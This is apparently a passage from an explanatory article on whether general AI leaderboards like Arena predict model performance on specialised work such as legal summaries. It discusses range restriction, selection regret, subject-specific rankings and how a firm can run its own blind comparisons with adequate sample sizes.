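A voter can only penalise a false statement if they recognise it. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of LAB's criteria on Artificial Analysis' board, the highest share in the top fifteen, but made 1.68 material false statements per task, compared with 0.09 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Muse Spark had the higher Arena rating, 1498 against Sol's 1480 a month earlier. A firm therefore can't infer from a high Arena rating that a model will report the firm's documents truthfully. The comparison doesn't prove that Arena's voters overlooked errors, because the two models may be equally accurate in everyday chat, where there are no long files to misreport.

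A voter who hasn't read the file will find it even harder to notice an omission, such as an alibi missing from a summary. Seeing two answers side by side helps if only one leaves out the fact. If both do, the voter may choose the better-written one.

Confident, well-formatted code can similarly win a vote even if nobody runs it, as Mercor points out. Mercor sells tests graded by experts and competes with Arena for customers, but its criticism is fair for any comparison in which people only read the code.

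Votes on short exchanges also provide little evidence of how well models handle long jobs. If one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 98%, hardly anyone would notice the difference on a single step. But over 50 steps, if any error spoils the result, the first model finishes 61% of its tasks correctly and the second 36%. This could partly explain why Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are level on Arena and so far apart on freelance projects, although the published scores don't show where the weaker attempts failed.

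Agents can sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes, which a vote on one reply doesn't test either. In Harvey's first results, where the best model passed only 7.1% of tasks, agents that revised their work after checking it scored 1.5 points higher on average. Better agents may be more likely to revise, so the checking may not have caused the whole difference.

### The best evidence that rankings carry over

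The strongest evidence in Arena's favour comes from the same legal scores. Arena's top four models in the table, Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Neon and Muse Wonder, are also the top four of the fourteen on Vals AI's version of LAB. If the two rankings were unrelated, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. A firm that shortlisted Arena's top four would have included the top scorer on LAB.

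The pattern is less impressive than those odds suggest. Three of the four models come from one company, so they aren't independent successes, and searching any table will turn up some patterns by chance. Carbon, ranked first on Arena, scored the lowest of the four, with 17.5% against Argon's 27.1%. With only 120 tasks, Argon's score has a margin of error of about eight points, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

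Much of the disagreement between Arena and LAB comes from two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Without them, tau rises from 0.30 to 0.48. A law firm might well consider buying either, so there is no good reason to exclude them. But the result suggests that Arena's order was a fair guide to this test for most of the other models and badly wrong for these two, both made by Anthropic.

Arena's ranking also matches Vals AI's more closely when the list includes weaker models. Beam 1.0 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which Arena ranks 117th and 149th, both score below all fourteen models on Vals AI's leaderboard, and adding them raises tau from 0.30 to 0.47. Even Mercor, a rival with reason to play Arena down, recommends using it to narrow a broad field before testing the remaining models on professional tasks.

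It is less clear whether the four shortlisted models would do as well under stricter grading. Of the four, only Muse Wonder is in Artificial Analysis' top fifteen entries for legal work, where a model fails the whole task if it makes a single material false statement.

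## Choosing a model for a specialised task

A law firm that wants to buy a single model needs to know which one is best for its work, so a good shortlist from a leaderboard isn't enough. A leaderboard's rankings can correlate well with performance on a task across all models and still put the wrong model first, because much of the correlation comes from the difference between strong and weak models.

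### A general ability across benchmarks

Benchmarks in different subjects tend to rank models in similar orders. Epoch AI, a research group, compared benchmarks two at a time and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a match in subject adds only 0.11.

Factor analysis estimates a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models on ten benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Kearns describes an earlier study of 29 models that found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, but comprehension was correlated with the other two, at 0.43 and 0.51.

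Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation on the benchmarks the models shared. Their program, BenchPress, uses this pattern to predict missing scores, with a median error of 4.6 points.

The general factor also helps to predict how well models do professional work. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in July 2026 to predict results on four benchmarks that stand in for paid work, including GDPval. A model's mean score on the other eleven benchmarks explained, on average, 77% of the variation in each of these four. A richer summary of the same scores raised this only to 81%.

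However, the general factor partly reflects the fact that newer models are better. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of its variation. Zhu therefore advises buyers to compare models from the same period. The advice is sound, but comparing models this way removes one of the main reasons the rankings agree.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. One deep ability may improve everything when it rises, or many separate abilities may rise together because customers want them all and developers work on them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but under the second explanation high scores are less useful to a buyer with unusual needs, because a developer that trains hard on code and mathematics may have done nothing to improve summaries of witness statements.

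A little evidence supports the second explanation. Besides the general factor, Epoch AI found a weaker pattern that separates models good at multi-step computer tasks from models good at vision and mathematics. The five models at the computer-task end were all versions of Claude. The pattern was only borderline significant, but the two models whose legal scores fitted Arena's order worst were also Claude models. A developer's priorities may well affect its models' performance in ways that a general ranking misses.

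### Preparation for the test

A benchmark in the right field doesn't guarantee the right order either. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 open models on 24 benchmarks. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means they put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. The tau was only slightly higher for two medical exams (0.62) and two mathematics tests (0.55).

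The researchers then trained every model on practice material for each benchmark before testing the model. The average tau rose to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of 276 benchmark pairs. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from how well each model's earlier training happened to suit each test.

A hospital that plans to train an open model on its own records can therefore trust a general ranking more than a hospital that will use a model without further training. But the experiment covered models with at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the tests were multiple-choice, so the result may not apply to the largest models or to long documents.

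### Range restriction

The average benchmark score in Zhu's study explained 77% of the variation in professional scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88. Suppose a leaderboard's scores have a slightly higher correlation, 0.9, with scores on the law firm's task across all models. If both sets of scores are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the part of the task score that can be predicted from the leaderboard score has a standard deviation of 0.9. The remaining part has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44.

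Now take only the strong models, and suppose their leaderboard scores spread a quarter as widely. The part that follows the leaderboard shrinks to 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.225. The other part stays at 0.44, because nothing about being near the top of a leaderboard makes a model's particular strengths and weaknesses go away. If r is the correlation over all models and k is the ratio of the two spreads, the correlation within the group is

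r × k / √(1 − r² + r² × k²) = 0.225 / √(0.19 + 0.051) = 0.46

Statisticians call this range restriction. The leaderboard explains 81% of the variation in task scores across all models, but only 21% within the group. If the scores follow normal distributions, the leaderboard puts 86% of all pairs of models in the right order, compared with 65% of pairs within the group (a tau of 0.30). Arena's tau with the legal scores of fourteen strong models was also 0.30, though the exact match must be partly luck.

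BenchPress shows the same effect in real scores. Its predictions put 83.8% of model pairs in the right order on a given benchmark, and 92.1% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart. For pairs less than five points apart, the figure is roughly 56%, not much better than chance. This last figure is estimated from the other two and the number of pairs in each group, and is approximate because Zeng and Papailiopoulos report medians across benchmarks rather than totals.

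### Selection regret

A wrong order matters to a buyer only if it leads to a worse purchase. Selection regret measures the loss directly:

selection regret = task score of the best available model − task score of the chosen model

Suppose the firm tests five models, counts the summaries that a solicitor would accept without changes, and compares the results with two leaderboards.

| Model | Acceptable summaries | Rank on leaderboard X | Rank on leaderboard Y |
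|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 4 | 2 |
| B | 79% | 3 | 3 |
| C | 78% | 2 | 4 |
| D | 77% | 1 | 5 |
| E | 60% | 5 | 1 |

Leaderboard Y agrees better with the firm's results, with a tau of 0.2 compared with −0.2 for X. But the firm's regret would be 3 points if it bought X's leader and 20 points if it bought Y's. Over 1,000 summaries, it would have 30 extra failures with X's leader and 200 with Y's.

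On Vals AI's legal tasks, a firm that chose Arena's leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, instead of the top scorer, Gemini 4 Argon, would have had a regret of 9.6 points. The fourteen models with both an Arena rating and a legal score averaged 14.1% on those tasks, so picking one at random would have meant an average regret of 13.0 points. Choosing Arena's leader would therefore have achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement over a random pick.

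The true regret was probably somewhat smaller, because the highest of fourteen uncertain scores is likely to be inflated by chance, as is the best score from several private tests on Arena.

### Rankings by subject in CoEval and LivingArena

Two studies from the summer of 2026 ranked models by subject and compared these rankings with a combined one. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) had language models write 25 questions in each of four subjects from one-line descriptions. Six models answered the questions, and judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored the answers.

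| Ranking | Gemini Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Code | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Legal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Combined | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between two subjects was 0.19. (The printed ranks give 0.22, possibly because of a tie that the table doesn't show.) Gemini Flash ranked first in the combined ranking but was best in only one of the four subjects. Apartsin and Aperstein conclude that most buyers who follow a generic leaderboard will choose the wrong model.

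The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The models are old, no person checked the scores in this experiment, and with only 25 questions per subject, chance could easily affect the rankings. When the researchers resampled the questions, GPT-4o-mini kept first place for code only 60% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo came last of six on the clinical questions, but it scored slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini in another experiment in the same paper, which used 40 clinical questions. The paper also reports only ranks for the four subjects, not scores, so it doesn't show how far a buyer's choice would have fallen short of the best model. Gemini Flash never finished below third, and its scores may have been close to the best.

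*LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) had ten newer models take turns writing questions for one another and answering them. Three other models checked the questions and marked the answers. The study ran a tournament in which models chose their own subjects, then six more that each covered a single subject, with 900 rounds apiece. The combined ranking from the six, weighted equally, had a Spearman's rho of 0.976 with the free-choice ranking, and no model moved more than one place.

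Rankings by subject varied more. GPT-5.2 was first in humanities and social science but ninth or tenth in everything else. DeepSeek V4 Flash was last in humanities and third in quantitative reasoning. The published ranks give an average tau of 0.49 between subjects, or 0.65 without humanities. Humanities is the least informative subject because the models answered 98.3% of its questions correctly, which left few errors to distinguish them.

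GPT-5.5 led the combined ranking, and it came first in three of the six subjects and second in the other three. A buyer who trusted the combined ranking would have done well in any of them. This result is much more encouraging than CoEval's, probably in part because the models in LivingArena had a wider range of ability. The bottom two, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ran with reasoning switched off or set to minimal, and models are easier to rank consistently when some have such a handicap.

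Like CoEval, LivingArena doesn't test professional work. Its ratings depend partly on how well a model writes exam questions, a skill few buyers need, and the researchers haven't had experts audit the marking. The correlation between its ratings and Arena's for the same ten models was only 0.406 (rho), so GPT-5.5's consistency doesn't mean that Arena's leader would do equally well across subjects.

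The two results are compatible. An average over subjects can be very stable because a model's strong and weak subjects offset each other, but they don't offset each other for a law firm that needs the model for one kind of work. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) drew sets of 1,000 questions from a large pool, including some sets that copied Chatbot Arena's mix of topics. It found that changing the mix could change which model a buyer would select, even when the overall structure of the leaderboard held.

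### Testing a shortlist on the firm's own work

Public rankings are good enough to produce a shortlist. The firm might take the top few models from Arena and the top few from a graded legal test, then remove any that cost too much or don't meet its confidentiality rules. Three or four candidates are enough. The firm should include a cheap model, because a large saving may be worth a small loss in quality.

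The firm should choose the prompts at random from its own files for the past year. If people choose cases from memory, the test will contain too many dramatic trials and too few routine disputes. If a rare kind of case is especially important, the firm can draw extra examples of it and report those results separately.

Overall scores can hide weak areas in the models and gaps in the tests. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites a mathematics test on which the overall score was 54%, but scores by topic ranged from 27% to 74%. The researchers also found 314 concepts, some of them legal, that never came up in a typical set of ten benchmarks.

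Before anyone sees a model's summary, the solicitors who will use the summaries should list, for each file, the facts that a summary must include, such as an alibi, and the mistakes that would make it unusable. This takes time, but a solicitor reads each file only once and can then check every model's summary against the same list. It is much quicker with files from cases that the solicitors have already worked on.

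The comparison should be blind. Someone who isn't judging removes the models' names, gives all the summaries the same layout and shuffles their order. The solicitors pick the better of two summaries, or call a tie, and separately record whether each one is good enough to use, since the better of the two may still be unusable.

The firm should then repeat part of the test with the instructions worded differently and with another setting for reasoning effort. If the same model stays ahead, the choice is fairly safe. If a different model comes out ahead, the firm can pick whichever one does well under all the conditions the firm expects to use.

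An LLM judge can extend the test to more files, but only after the firm has compared its verdicts with the solicitors'. If they agree on 80 of 100 comparisons, the true agreement rate could be from about 72% to 88%. The firm should also check whether the judge favours the same model in most of the 20 disagreements, since that can change which model wins.

Agreement among several LLM judges is no substitute for this check. CoEval gives less weight to judges that disagree with the rest, and this worked well against judges that Apartsin and Aperstein had made to score at random. But when they added five judges that all shared one error to four good ones, the ranking reversed. The judges also did much better on some tasks than on others. Their scores correlated at 0.86 with correctness on questions that have one right answer, but at only 0.23 with an automatic measure of quality on summaries,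 which are what the law firm wants to test. That measure is crude, so the second figure may understate how well the judges did.

### How many comparisons to make

Suppose the solicitors really do prefer model A's summaries to model B's 60% of the time. The firm wants an 80% chance of detecting this (the test's power), and it accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when the two models are equal (the significance level). The number of comparisons it needs is

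n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² = 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The number rises steeply as the models get closer:

| True preference for the better model | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

In November 2026, Arena scores implied that voters would prefer the first-placed model to the fifteenth about 55% of the time. Few firms could afford to run enough comparisons to detect a difference that small.

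These figures count only comparisons with a winner. If a third of all comparisons end in ties, the firm needs 291 to get 194 with a winner. The comparisons also have to be independent, which in practice means using a different file for each one. If two solicitors both judge the same 97 files and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, their 194 verdicts carry about as much information as 129 independent ones.

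Four candidates make six pairs, and testing them all would take 1,164 comparisons. The firm can cut this to 582 by testing only its current favourite against each of the other three. Each of these three tests could give a false positive, and keeping the combined risk at 5% raises the requirement from 194 to about 259 comparisons per pair.

Existing ratings can reduce the work of evaluating models on a new task. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) starts from a model's general rating and uses new comparisons to estimate how much the model's rating on the new task differs from it. The paper reports savings of up to 77% for a new task, measured against a project with 10,000 human judgements, so a firm with 200 comparisons may not save as much. The method also pulls each estimate towards the general ranking, which helps if the task is typical but is misleading otherwise.

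A firm choosing a model can often manage with fewer comparisons than a scientist would want, because it has to choose whether or not the result is statistically significant. The sensible choice is whichever model is ahead. If users truly prefer the better model in 60% of comparisons, it will be ahead after 50 comparisons about 92% of the time, counting a tie as half. If the true preference is closer to 50%, the firm will choose the worse model more often, but those mistakes will matter less.

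### When a test costs more than it saves

If each comparison takes ten minutes, 194 of them take about 32 hours of solicitors' time, not counting the time needed to choose files and write criteria. Suppose a firm produces 400 summaries a year, and picking the wrong model would raise the share of bad ones by 3 percentage points. That firm would get 12 extra bad summaries a year. If each takes an hour to fix, the test takes almost three times as long as fixing them. A firm that produces 10,000 summaries a year, with a difference of 10 percentage points, would get 1,000 extra bad ones, and fixing those would take far longer than the test.

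The firm doesn't know in advance how much worse its chosen model will be than the best one, but a pilot of 20 or 30 files will usually reveal any large difference between the candidates. If they seem about equally good, the firm can reasonably buy the cheapest. It can also skip the pilot if a public benchmark already grades nearly the same work and one model is well ahead, or if changing models later is easy and people will check every summary.

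Test results also go out of date as new models are released. A test that takes three months may finish after a better candidate has come out. The files and criteria stay useful for longer than the scores, so the firm should keep them private and reuse them. The second test then takes much less work than the first.

For rare and serious errors, even 194 files are too few. If a model invents no facts in 194 summaries, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. A counselling service that fears one dangerous reply in 5,000 conversations won't find it by sampling ordinary ones. It would do better to have clinicians write prompts likely to provoke the mistake, as the professionals did in CounselBench.
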